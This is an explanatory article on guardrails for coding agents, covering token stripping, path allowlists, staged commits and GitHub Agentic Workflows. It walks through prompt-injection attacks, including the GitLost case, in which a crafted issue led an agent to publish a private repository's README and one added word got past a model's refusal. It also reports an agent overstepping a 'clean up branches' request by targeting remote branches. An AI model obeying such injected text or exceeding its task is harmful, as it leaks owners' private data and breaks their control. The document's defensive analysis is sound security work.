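# Token stripping and path allowlists as guardrails for coding agents that can write files

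## What a coding agent can reach, and the three guardrails

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, runs commands and edits files in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Companies and open-source projects use coding agents to fix bugs, write tests and update documentation. Many agents run in automated workflows, such as jobs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. These workflows execute on a temporary machine called a runner, and the agent has whatever permissions the runner gives it. Agents may read text written by strangers, and they make mistakes, so operators want limits that hold even when the model's judgement fails.

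One design combines three guardrails. Before the agent starts, token stripping removes credentials from everything it can read. A credential is any secret that grants access to a service, such as a password, a signing key or a token (a string that lets its holder act on the service). A path allowlist names the files or directories that may change and blocks changes to anything else. In a staged commit, the agent only proposes a change, and a separate trusted step checks it, commits it (records it in the repository's history) and opens it for review.

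### One run of an agent

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's own coding agent handles a request. The software puts the user's input into the model's instructions, the model calls tools, and the plan is updated with the results until there is an output to return. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) formalizes the same cycle. The model reads the context $ctx$, which is the transcript so far, and emits a proposal $(t, \mathbf{a})$, which is the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, executes the tool and appends the result $o$, so the next round starts from $ctx \cdot o$.

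A coding agent's tools can read files, write files or execute commands. Executing commands has by far the broadest effects, because an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite the repository's history or install packages. The model only produces text. The harness turns that text into actions and can block an action before it runs.

How much of this a person sees depends on the deployment. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, grades agents from level 0 to level 5 by what a human still approves. At level 3, the agent runs commands while someone supervises the session and approves the risky steps. At level 4, the human sees only the finished outcome, such as a pull request (a proposed change awaiting review). The same product can run at either level. An agent that starts automatically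 when something happens in a repository is at level 4, so a person can spot problems only after the run has finished.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes it follow someone other than its user. Bouras and colleagues list five places in a repository where such text can appear: the README file, the instruction files that agents load automatically, reusable prompt files known as skills, comments in source code, and the output of commands. Only the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the user's private settings deserve trust, but they arrive in the same transcript as the untrusted text.

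Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. Developers can label some passages as data and train the model to prefer its user's instructions, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate data from instructions. David C thinks there is a good chance that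 nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

Coding makes the separation harder still. Jha and colleagues point out that documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as the commands for installing a program. A filter that removed every instruction from a README would remove most of what makes it useful.

Model developers have greatly reduced the success rate of attacks. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying of the company's coding agent, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned found no successful injections against its Opus 5 model in 72 scenarios of ten runs each, though Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that a researcher then published attacks that worked in most of the few runs tried. An operator who lets anyone open an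 issue still has to plan for attacks outside the test set.

### Hijacked agents and mistaken agents

An agent can do damage without an attacker. In its explanation of Claude Code's automatic approval mode, Anthropic distinguishes between prompt injection, honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked. In one example from the company's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a repository), and the agent turned to the branches on the remote server. Anthropic classifies this as scope escalation.

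Jha and colleagues put both failures in a single class, the compromised agent, because an agent with granted permissions can do the same harm whether someone manipulated it or it was merely unreliable. The difference still matters for choosing defences. A detector of malicious text can't catch a mistake, because there is no such text to find, but refusing to delete the branch works in both cases. The likely damage also differs. An attacker will look for the most valuable credential on the machine and try to steal it, while a mistaken agent tends to break things close to its task, though an agent stuck on a problem may also look for a workaround elsewhere.

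### Where credentials sit

By default, according to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the company's account of how it secures agents, everything in a GitHub Actions job runs in the same trust domain. Secrets lie in places that every process on the machine can see, and an agent with a command line is one of those processes. The usual places, on a runner or on a developer's own computer, are these:

- Environment variables, the named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Workflows often deliver secrets this way, and the agent's commands inherit them.
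- Configuration files, including the keys for outside tools, and the SSH keys with which a machine logs in to other machines.
- Git settings. Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, can store a token so that later uploads need no password.
- Other processes. Linux presents information about running programs as if it were a set of files, and those files can include another program's environment variables.
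- Logged-in command-line tools. Once a developer has signed in to a cloud provider or a code host, the tool keeps the login, and the agent can act under it without ever reading the secret.

On GitHub, a coding agent can also reach workflow logs, where earlier steps may have printed a secret. The agent has its own credential too, because every call to the model needs authentication.

A runner is usually easier to clear of credentials than a developer's laptop, because it disappears after the job and the workflow's author chose what to put on it. A laptop may hold years of forgotten logins, and searching it for strings that look like keys will miss a tool that is already signed in.

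### Blast radius, with an example

The blast radius of an agent is everything that a hijacked or mistaken agent could read, change, send or cause to run before someone stops it. It is the union of four sets:

$$B = C \cup W \cup N \cup X$$

Here $C$ is what the agent's credentials permit, $W$ the files it can write, $N$ the places it can send data, and $X$ whatever later executes the files in $W$. Operators easily overlook $X$. If an agent changes a build script, the script may run an hour later on another machine with other credentials, and whatever those credentials permit is then also part of the blast radius. David C similarly measures the impact of an injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

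How bad each failure would be depends on both the size of the harm and whether anyone can undo it. Restoring a deleted file from version history takes a minute, but nobody can make a password secret again once a stranger has read it.

Consider an agent that repairs documentation in a public repository. It starts when anyone opens an issue, reads the issue and the relevant pages, and edits them. The runner holds a token that can write to the repository. It also holds a token for publishing the project's package and a key to the project's cloud account, which other jobs need and this one does not. With no guardrails, the blast radius looks like this:

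| Within reach | What the agent could do | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository write token | Change code without review, delete branches, post or edit issues and comments | Mostly, from version history and other people's copies; not for users who have already run bad code |
| Package-publishing token | Release a new version to everyone who installs the package | In part: maintainers can withdraw the version but cannot remove it from machines that installed it |
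| Cloud key | Read, alter or delete stored data; start or stop servers | Only where backups exist that the key cannot delete; copied data stays copied |
| Writable files | Alter any file in the working copy, including build scripts, workflow definitions and the agent's own instruction files | Yes, if someone notices before anything runs them |
| Network and public comments | Send out credentials and anything those credentials can read | No: maintainers can cancel a leaked key, but not the disclosure or any use made of it |
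| Later jobs and contributors' machines | Run altered files with credentials that the agent never held | Depends on what those credentials permit |

The task called for a corrected paragraph.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

This setup violates the principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s and holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its first purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to an agent that makes a mistake as well as to one that has been hijacked. By this standard, the package token and the cloud key should not be on the documentation agent's runner. The principle is harder to apply to the agent's tools. GitHub describes a trade-off between security and utility, because coding requires broad access to compilers, scripts and repository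 state, and nobody knows in advance exactly which of them a given repair will need.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how a user can trick a program into misusing its authority. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its home directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

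Hardy traces the failure to a program that had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not state which one it was using for a given request. He also shows that making the compiler refuse the billing file's name would not be enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and someone would have to revise the compiler for every new one. That is a good argument for listing what a program may access instead of what it may not.

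Like the compiler, the documentation agent takes direction from a stranger, here through an issue, and acts with the maintainers' token. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion. David C also cites a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. A stranger can normally propose a change to a public repository but not merge it, so under this rule an agent working from a stranger's issue could also propose changes but not merge them.

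Willison's lethal trifecta, from June 2025, is a test for one harm, data theft. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. His example is an official GitHub connector that provided all three by letting an agent read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests. The documentation agent also has all three, although its repository is public. The credentials are the private data, the issue is the untrusted content, and a public comment could carry data out even if a firewall blocked every other channel.

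Removing any one ingredient stops the theft but may not prevent other damage. An agent with a cloud key and no way to send data out can still delete a database. Willison's test therefore covers only part of the blast radius, and operators need further limits on destructive actions and on changes that run later.

### The guardrails

Token stripping shrinks $C$, the set of actions that credentials permit, and leaves fewer credentials to steal. The operator has to clear every place where credentials are stored, since a token left in the git settings works as well as one in an environment variable. The agent still needs access to some services, including the model itself. For these, the operator can run a credential broker, a trusted process outside the agent's sandbox that adds the credential to approved requests so that the agent never sees it. (A sandbox is a set of limits on files, processes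 and network access that the operating system or a container enforces regardless of what the model decides.) A broker prevents the credential from being copied, but the agent can still do anything the broker approves.

A path allowlist shrinks $W$, the files the agent can write, and therefore $X$, whatever later executes them. For the documentation agent, the list might hold a single directory. Most allowlists also need exceptions inside the writable area, called protected files. The system blocks changes to these files because they alter builds, permissions or the agent's own instructions. For example, a documentation directory can easily contain a program, such as the script that builds the website, which the agent could otherwise change.

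The staged commit moves the repository write token from the agent to a separate step, which the agent can influence only through its proposal. That step can apply fixed rules, such as a limit on pull requests per run, and a person can read the result before it takes effect. This is useful even after thorough token stripping. GitHub notes that an agent without secrets could still flood maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests if nothing vetted its output.

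Operators can check paths when the agent writes a file or when the trusted step commits the change, and the two checks catch different things. Bouras and colleagues built a write-time check into a harness called CapScope, which in their tests cut successful injections from between 33 and 47 of 75 runs to 3. Before each write, the harness resolves the path to its real location, so that a link inside a permitted directory cannot lead out of it, and compares the result with the permitted prefix. The harness refuses a forbidden write before it does any damage, and the agent can try something else. But the check covers only writes made through the harness's file tools. If the agent is allowed to run the project's tests, it runs the project's code, which can write wherever the operating system allows. Bouras and colleagues say a sandbox is still necessary for this reason.

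A commit-time check examines the final diff between the old and new versions of the repository and rejects it if any changed path is not on the allowlist. This works whether the agent made the change with an editing tool, a command or a test. The check misses anything outside the diff, such as a file changed elsewhere on the runner, or a script that the agent altered, ran and restored. It also happens too late to stop data from leaving over the network during the run. The check must run where the agent could not have altered it, which on a runner with a single trust domain means in a separate job.

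Both checks examine where a change is made but not what it contains. Bouras and colleagues open their paper with a case in which a planted test result leads an agent to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file, which an agent repairing that module might well have permission to edit. Similarly, the documentation agent could write a page with instructions to install the wrong package. The edit would pass because the page's path is on the allowlist, and only someone who read the page would notice the error.

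## GitHub Agentic Workflows: a read-only agent and a separate job that commits

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, is the fullest deployed example of the three guardrails working together. A maintainer describes a task in plain language in a Markdown file, with settings in a block at the top (the front matter). A compiler turns the file into a standard Actions workflow. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 11 June and listed documentation updates among the intended uses.

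GitHub designed the system assuming that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. The evidence for how the system works comes mostly from GitHub's own documentation, which describes the intended behaviour in detail but can't show how well the system resists attacks.

### The agent's container

Suppose the maintainers move the documentation agent to this system, and a stranger opens an issue that starts a run. The runner is a virtual machine that hosts several containers, which are isolated environments with their own view of the files and network. The agent runs in one container, and trusted helper programs and the credentials they need are in the others.

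GitHub keeps the model key in a separate proxy container and configures the agent to send its model traffic there, so the agent can call the model at every step without having the key. A hijacked agent can still spend the maintainers' model budget during the run, but it can't copy the key and keep spending afterwards.

The agent reads issues and code on GitHub in a similar way, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A gateway in its own container starts the tool servers and has sole access to their credentials, including the GitHub token. Like the proxy, the gateway is a credential broker, so the agent can still read anything on GitHub that the token can. A token that covers one public repository exposes much less than one that covers a whole organisation.

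The container has no direct route to the internet. A private network connects it to a firewall, which passes traffic only to listed destinations.

Hiding the runner's files is harder, because the agent needs the compilers and scripts installed there. GitHub mounts the runner's entire file system read-only in the container and covers selected paths with empty in-memory directories. The agent starts with this masked view as its root directory, so it can run the installed tools without altering them, and it can write only where its task requires. The masks hide only the listed paths, so if an earlier step saves a credential somewhere else, the agent may still be able to read it.

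GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), in the version dated 1 October, sets a looser minimum than this. The agent's job may hold a read-level token, but no write permission of any kind:

$$P_{\text{agent}} \cap \{\text{issues:write},\ \text{pull-requests:write},\ \text{contents:write},\ \ldots\} = \varnothing$$

Here $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the set of permissions that the compiled workflow gives the agent's job. A script can verify this rule by reading the workflow file. GitHub also requires that the agent have no way to obtain the write job's credentials at any point during the run. It relies on manual audits and code review to check this, because a token leaked through a log or a stray file wouldn't appear in a list of permissions.

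### Requests and the job that carries them out

The agent can't post a comment or push a branch. It can only request such an operation through a tool server called safe outputs, which checks that the request has the right structure and adds it as one line to a file. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, maintainers choose which operations the agent may request and how many of each. For most types that write new content, such as issues, comments and pull requests, the default limit is one per run. If maintainers don't choose any operations, the agent can create one issue.

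After the agent exits, GitHub Actions stores the file as an artifact attached to the run, and a later job downloads it. GitHub's specification rules out environment variables, network connections and shared file systems for this handover. Artifact storage leaves an audit trail and makes tampering easier to detect.

The later job holds the write permission, which it needs to create branches and commits when it opens a pull request. The documentation agent's old token granted much the same access, but fixed code now controls how that access is used, and the agent supplies only data.

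The separate write job helps against the confused deputy problem, for example when the agent comments on an issue. By default, the job takes the issue number from the event that started the run, and GitHub requires it to ignore any number the agent supplies. An injected instruction can change the comment's text but can't send it to a different issue. Maintainers can turn off this protection with a wildcard setting that lets the agent choose the target.

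Before it acts, the system also filters the content with fixed rules that drop operations the maintainers didn't enable, remove unwanted links and look for secrets. Secret detection works well for secrets already known to GitHub, because the system can search for exact matches. It has to detect other secrets by the typical format of a key. GitHub rates this method as only moderately effective in the May 2026 version of the specification, because new formats evade detection.

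According to *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows*, a June 2026 article on DevOps.com, a threat-detection job then scans all proposed changes before the system applies them. GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists what the job's language model looks for: prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code in the patch. If it finds any of them, the workflow fails. By default the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent, and it reads text that an attacker may have shaped, so an injection that works on the agent may well work on the detector too. The detector is a useful extra layer, but the permissions and path rules don't depend on it.

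### From patch to draft pull request

Code changes take the same route as comments, with the changed files attached. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* and the current settings reference together give these steps:

1. The agent commits its changes to its local copy of the repository. These commits have no effect on GitHub.
2. The system exports everything since the original checkout. The older format is a patch, a text file that records the lines added and removed. The current default is a git bundle, which also preserves merge commits and the author of each commit.
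3. The write job checks out the repository on its own machine and fetches the latest version of the target branch.
4. The job checks the size of the change and the paths it touches. If the change breaks a rule, the job refuses it.
5. The job applies the change to a new branch. If someone has edited the same lines in the meantime and git can't reconcile the versions, the job applies the change to the older commit from which the agent started, and the pull request shows the conflict.
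6. The job pushes the branch and opens a draft pull request. Nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it as ready.

The agent can suggest a branch name, but the job replaces invalid characters and adds a random suffix, so by default the agent can't overwrite an existing branch. The agent also can't turn a draft into an ordinary pull request, because the job takes the draft setting only from the workflow file.

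By default, each run can open one pull request, with at most 100 files and a patch of up to 4,096 kilobytes. In May the patch limit was 1,024 kilobytes. If the job can't create the pull request, for example because the organisation's settings forbid it, the job opens an issue about the change instead. It also cancels the run's remaining requests, so the agent doesn't post a comment announcing a fix when there is no pull request.

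### The path rules

The exact rules are in GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, which covers three separate settings.

Every file in the patch must match at least one pattern in `allowed-files`, or the job refuses the change. In these patterns, `*` matches any characters except a slash and `**` matches slashes too, so `docs/*` covers only the files directly inside the directory, while `docs/**` also covers its subdirectories. The setting has no default, so unless the maintainers write a list, the agent can propose changes to any ordinary source file.

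`protected-files` determines what happens when a patch touches a protected file. Protection is on by default and covers:

- package manifests and lockfiles, such as `package.json`, `go.mod` and `requirements.txt`, which list the outside code that a project installs
- agents' instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`
- `CODEOWNERS`, which names the people who must review particular files
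- `README.md` and other common top-level documents, because agents often load them as context
- `.github/` and every other top-level directory whose name starts with a dot

`excluded-files` removes matching files when the system generates the patch, so they should never reach the commit, and neither of the other checks applies to them. GitHub describes the removal as an option to the command that writes patches, so a maintainer who uses the default bundle format would be wise to check on a trial run that the branch also omits the files.

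In symbols, let $F$ be the set of files the agent changed, $E$ the excluded files, $A$ the files that match the allowlist and $P$ the protected files. The checks apply to $F' = F \setminus E$. The allowlist requires

$$F' \subseteq A$$

and the protected-file policy takes effect whenever

$$F' \cap P \neq \varnothing.$$

The allowlist and file protection are independent checks, and a change must pass both. The agent's changes to `package.json` are accepted only if the file is on the allowlist and its protection is turned off.

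In May, GitHub documented three policies for protected files, and the default was to block the change. The current reference has four:

| Policy | What the write job does when a patch touches a protected file |
|---|---|
| `request-review` (default) | Opens the pull request with a warning at the top and submits a review that requests changes |
| `blocked` | Refuses the whole patch |
| `fallback-to-issue` | Pushes the branch but opens an issue for a person to review, with no pull request |
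| `allowed` | Applies no restriction |

The new default is weaker because a changed manifest, which used to stop the patch, now produces a pull request that a person has to reject. The warning may come without a formal review, because the bot that opened the pull request may be unable to review it. If the review fails, GitHub withholds automatic merging. Maintainers who set up a workflow in the spring and expect a hard block need to write `blocked` explicitly.

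Protection also depends on file names. A `requirements.txt` inside `docs/` is protected because GitHub matches manifests anywhere in the repository. But a website build script named `docs/build.sh` would match nothing on the published list, so if the allowlist included `docs/**`, the agent could change the script without triggering either check. Allowing only Markdown files under `docs/` would prevent this.

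### One patch under three configurations

Suppose the stranger's issue contains an injected instruction. The documentation agent corrects `docs/install.md`, as asked, but also adds a dependency to `package.json` and edits a workflow file under `.github/workflows/`.

| Configuration | Allowlist check | Protected-file check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | None set | Two files match; the policy asks for review | No pull request, because the default token can't push workflow files; an issue instead |
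| `allowed-files: docs/**` | Fails on two files | Makes no difference | Whole patch refused |
| All three files on the allowlist, `protected-files: blocked` | Passes | Fails on two files | Whole patch refused |

With the default settings, the path checks alone would let all three changes into a pull request with a warning. But pushing a change to a workflow file requires a permission that the standard Actions token can't hold, and maintainers can grant it only through a GitHub App, a separately registered identity with its own credentials. The push containing all three changes should therefore fail, and the job should fall back to opening an issue. If the agent had left the workflow file alone, the pull request would have opened, and it would have been up to a reviewer to notice the new dependency.

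The `docs/**` allowlist suits this agent best. With it, the job rejects the patch even if someone has set the protected-file policy to `allowed`. But the job doesn't apply part of a patch, so the correct edit to the installation page is lost too.

Maintainers could end up with the configuration that lists all three files by reusing one allowlist for several agents. The allowlist would no longer stop the patch, but the block on protected files still would. To let the patch through, the maintainers would have to relax that block, turn on workflow changes and supply a GitHub App, and they are unlikely to do all three by accident.

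Adding `package.json` and `.github/**` to `excluded-files` would let the correction through. The system would drop both files, and the remaining patch would pass the `docs/**` allowlist and open as a normal draft. But the reviewer would see a one-page edit with no sign that the agent had tried to change a workflow. Exclusion is reasonable for files that tools regenerate on every run, but refusal is better for files that the agent has no reason to touch, because the maintainers then learn that something went wrong.

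### Automated tests on agent pull requests

Most projects run tests automatically when someone opens a pull request (continuous integration), but an agent's pull request doesn't start these tests by default. The write job normally pushes with the token that GitHub Actions issues to each workflow, and a push made with that token doesn't start other workflows. GitHub Actions has this rule to keep workflows from triggering one another in an endless loop.

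Maintainers can get around the rule by supplying a different token. Once the pull request is open, the write job uses that token to push an empty commit, which starts the tests. If a repository secret has the name GitHub reserves for this token, agentic workflows use it automatically unless configured otherwise, so a maintainer who adds it for one agent may turn on tests for others.

Turning on the tests increases the damage the agent's changes can do. A test machine then runs the new branch within minutes, probably before anyone has read it, whereas with the tests off, nothing runs the changes until a person decides to. The test machine is outside the agent's container, has none of its restrictions and may hold its own credentials. The compromised release of the coding tool Cline also happened through a later job.

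This matters less if the allowlist limits the agent to Markdown pages, because the tests then have little new code to run. If the agent writes code, the maintainers should first remove credentials from the test jobs. They can also have the write job push to a fork (a linked copy of the repository) that belongs to the automation, because GitHub normally withholds repository secrets from tests that a fork triggers.

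Leaving the tests off is also risky, because the reviewer doesn't know whether the change works and may run the branch on a laptop full of credentials. That could be worse than running it on a test machine.

### What a reviewer has to catch

The pull request reviewer has to judge whatever the path rules and filters let through. GitHub accepts in its specification that an agent that stays within its limits may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content", and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

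For the documentation agent, the most serious case is still the page that recommends the wrong package. To catch it, a reviewer has to know the right package name or look it up. Reviewers face a similar problem with a new dependency in `package.json`, because the warning at the top of the pull request draws attention to the file but doesn't show whether the package is trustworthy.

A Markdown file can contain comments that don't appear on the rendered page but that another agent would later read as context. A reviewer who looks only at the rendered page will miss them. The agent that made the change also writes the pull request's title and description. If someone has hijacked that agent, its summary may describe only the harmless part of the change, so the reviewer has to judge the changed lines directly.

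The default limits don't keep a pull request small enough for this kind of reading. At 80 characters per line, 4,096 kilobytes is more than 50,000 lines, which is more than anyone will read carefully. An agent that corrects paragraphs could work with a limit of a few files and a few dozen kilobytes. The limit of one pull request per run also doesn't restrict the number of runs. If every new issue starts the agent, twenty issues can produce twenty pull requests. Maintainers can have the system close old pull requests automatically, which keeps the list short but doesn't give anyone more time to read them.

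### Review load

Research on human developers gives some idea of the pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In mid-2025, the company committed to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI tools. By April 2026, output per developer was 2.09 times its level before the mandate.

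If total review hours and the average size of a pull request stay the same, reviewers facing 2.09 times as many pull requests have about 48% as much time for each one. The company could avoid this by assigning more people to review, making pull requests smaller or letting software do part of the checking. Otherwise reviewers have to read faster or let a queue build up.

He and colleagues studied a large number of pull requests over a long period, but all of them came from a single company that was already enthusiastic about AI. Other changes at the company during those years may have contributed to the increase. The measure was also the company's target, so engineers had a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count more than the amount of code to read. The pull requests also came from employees using AI tools, whose colleagues knew them and could ask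 what a change was for. A reviewer has much less context when an agent works from a stranger's issue.

The doubling makes it unwise to rely on careful reading as the main defence while the number of pull requests grows, even though it doesn't measure how many malicious or mistaken changes a busy reviewer would miss. Strict path rules help because they reduce what people have to read. A reviewer who knows that a patch contains only Markdown can concentrate on whether the page is accurate.

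### Changes that no one reviews

Human review is also optional in parts of the system. GitHub notes that some outputs can publish content or merge pull requests automatically, depending on the settings. Automatic merging is off by default. If the maintainers turn it on, GitHub merges a pull request once it has passed the required tests and received the required approvals. In a repository that requires no approvals, a misleading documentation page could go live without anyone reading it.

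GitHub holds back automatic merging and requires an independent review when a change to a protected file triggers the `request-review` policy, or when the threat detector raises a caution or fails to run. None of these conditions would apply to a plausible page under `docs/` that the detector passed.

Comments have no draft stage, so once the maintainers allow them, the write job publishes each one as soon as it passes the filters. A comment can hold 65,536 characters, enough for several source files. A filter that searches for links and keys doesn't stop ordinary code. In July 2026, private code leaked from this system through a comment that the rules permitted.

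## GitLost: private code leaked through a permitted comment

Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, disclosed an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows on 6 July 2026 and named it GitLost. Its researchers opened an issue in a public repository, and an agent replied with a public comment containing the contents of a file from a private repository. The agent changed no files and never held the credential that gave it access to the private repository.

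The researchers used their own account and leaked only a private test README with a title and one other line. As of September, nobody had reported a confirmed attack on a real organisation (Cross, 2026, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*). But the same method would have leaked any file the agent could read.

### From the issue to the public comment

Levi's *GitLost*, Noma's own account, describes a workflow that starts when someone assigns an issue. The workflow's agent reads the issue's title and body and replies with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private. mcp.directory's *GitLost*, which analyses the files Noma published, adds that the model was Claude Opus 4.6. The workflow declared only read permissions, and a comment was the only output it allowed.

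The attack went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine message from a sales executive. Among other requests, it asked for the README of the public repository and the README of a private one.
2. Someone or something assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent treated the questions as part of its task and requested both files through the gateway.
4. The gateway fetched them with a token that covered both repositories.
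5. The agent put both texts in a reply and asked to post it as a comment.
6. The write job posted the comment under the issue, where anyone could read it.

Levi says an attacker needs no coding skills, access or credentials, but the attacker needs an ordinary GitHub account. This workflow also wouldn't start until the issue was assigned. Levi says an automation assigned it, while mcp.directory reports that the researchers did. The difference matters little to an organisation that assigns new issues automatically, and Levi found that the attack also worked with other triggers.

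### Where the read access came from

GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that the agent's GitHub tools can normally read only the current repository and all public ones. To let them read other private repositories, the owner has to add a personal access token, which carries a user's own access rights, or a GitHub App. According to the newsletter ipenewsletter, the credential in GitLost was an optional personal access token with read access to every repository in the organisation.

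GitHub's setup instructions for that token let the owner grant access to specific repositories or to all of them. Choosing all lets one token serve every workflow, but each workflow can then read every repository. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced on 11 June that workflows can run on the token built into GitHub Actions, so maintainers have one less reason to keep a token with access to everything. Reading a second private repository still requires an extra credential.

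The attacker did not need to steal this token, because the gateway used it on the agent's behalf. The code leaked because the agent could read private repositories, read a stranger's issue and post a public comment, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

### What each guardrail did

Most of the guardrails worked as designed, but they addressed other kinds of harm.

| Guardrail | State in the demonstration | Effect on the leak |
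|---|---|---|
| Credentials kept outside the agent's container | Active | The agent never saw the token, but the gateway used it to fetch the private file |
| Read-only permissions | Active | None: the attack only needed to read |
| Network firewall | Active | None: the text left through the write job |
| Path allowlist and protected files | Not applicable | The agent proposed no file changes |
| Limit of one comment per run | Active by default | One comment was enough |
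| Comments restricted to the issue that started the run | Active by default | The private text went to the attacker's own issue, which was public |
| Filters for secrets and links | Active by default | A plain README gave them nothing to remove |
| Human approval before posting | Not set up | The write job posted the reply at once |

The gateway also had a rule limiting which repositories the agent could read. GitHub sets this to "all" by default, which means every repository the token can access, according to the gateway's documentation, *gh-aw-mcpg*. A second rule governed outputs, and in this workflow it accepted everything. As mcp.directory points out, this rule checked the type of action requested but not whether the comment contained text from another repository.

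Another guardrail hides text by untrusted authors from the agent. According to GitHub's FAQ, in public repositories the gateway by default removes anything not written by an owner, member or collaborator. That should keep a stranger's injected instruction away from the model. mcp.directory lists this filter among the active defences, but it's unclear whether the account that opened the test issue counted as an outsider. If it belonged to the repository's owner, the demonstration doesn't show that a stranger's issue would have passed the filter. But an agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read them, and GitHub tells maintainers of such workflows to turn the filter off.

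The clearest failure was in a guardrail that relied on a model's judgement. Levi tried several variations of the issue and found that adding one word made the model answer instead of refusing. mcp.directory reads this as bypassing the threat-detection job, but Levi's description fits a refusal by the agent itself at least as well. If the detection job was running, as mcp.directory says, it also let the reply through. A README with no key in it is not a malicious patch or clearly a leaked secret, so the job would have had to recognise the injection to block the reply. An attacker can also keep trying, since each new variation only requires opening another issue.

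### Vulnerability or misconfiguration

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, as does the headline of SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the configuration instead. mcp.directory quotes several developers who made the same objection in comments on Noma's test issue. One argued that Noma had manually created a token, granted it access to private repositories and then given it to an AI. Another cited GitHub's advice to grant access to as few repositories as possible.

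mcp.directory accepts the point about the token, but replies that a demonstration always has to create the conditions it is meant to test. It considers it more important to know how many organisations have connected a broad token to an agent that reacts to public issues. Its answer, "more than zero", is a guess.

If GitLost is a vulnerability in the product, GitHub has to fix it, and a change to the gateway could protect every workflow that adopts the new version, even those whose maintainers have never heard of the attack. If it is a misconfiguration, each organisation has to find its own tokens and narrow their access, and GitHub's main duty is to document the danger clearly.

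The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but that GitHub hadn't added it or responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but had issued no public statement, security advisory or CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities).

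On 12 July, six days after the disclosure, GitHub merged pull request 45113, which concerns protections against private data flowing to public places. Its description doesn't mention GitLost, so the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

The leak required both the owner's token and GitHub's defaults. The owner chose a token that covered private repositories. GitHub chose to make everything the token covered readable by default, and to allow any of it to be posted in a public comment. GitHub knew of the danger, because its own description of the security architecture, published in March, warned that a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public issues and comments. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a public precedent from 2025, in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a malicious public issue to exploit the connector that Willison used to illustrate the trifecta.

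"Critical" still seems too strong for a flaw that requires a broad token, a public trigger and a public output in the same workflow. But if an organisation has all three, the attack takes very little skill.

### Reading only one repository

The simplest remedy is to give an agent in a public repository no access to private ones. If the agent is hijacked, it then has no private code to publish. The rule from Willison and Bista's discussion leads to the same limit, because a stranger can't read the private repository and an agent working from the stranger's issue shouldn't be able to either.

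Owners can apply this limit with GitHub's `allowed-repos: current` setting, which restricts the agent's GitHub tools to the repository where the workflow runs. They can also narrow the token's access, which is the firmer limit because it still holds if someone later loosens the gateway's settings.

The documentation agent would lose nothing, since everything it needs is in one public repository. An agent that investigates bug reports would lose more, because the cause of an error in a public library may lie in a private server. An organisation may also want one agent to coordinate a change across a dozen repositories, which GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* explicitly supports. Such agents can use a token limited to named repositories, or a GitHub App, which GitHub prefers because it allows finer permissions and replaces its tokens automatically. Either option reduces how many repositories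 a hijacked agent can leak from, but doesn't protect the ones it can still access.

### Keeping private runs from publishing

If an agent needs private data, the organisation can restrict its output instead. The agent could write its findings to an issue in a private repository, and an employee could then answer the public question. The employee decides what to disclose, but the person who reported the bug has to wait for a reply.

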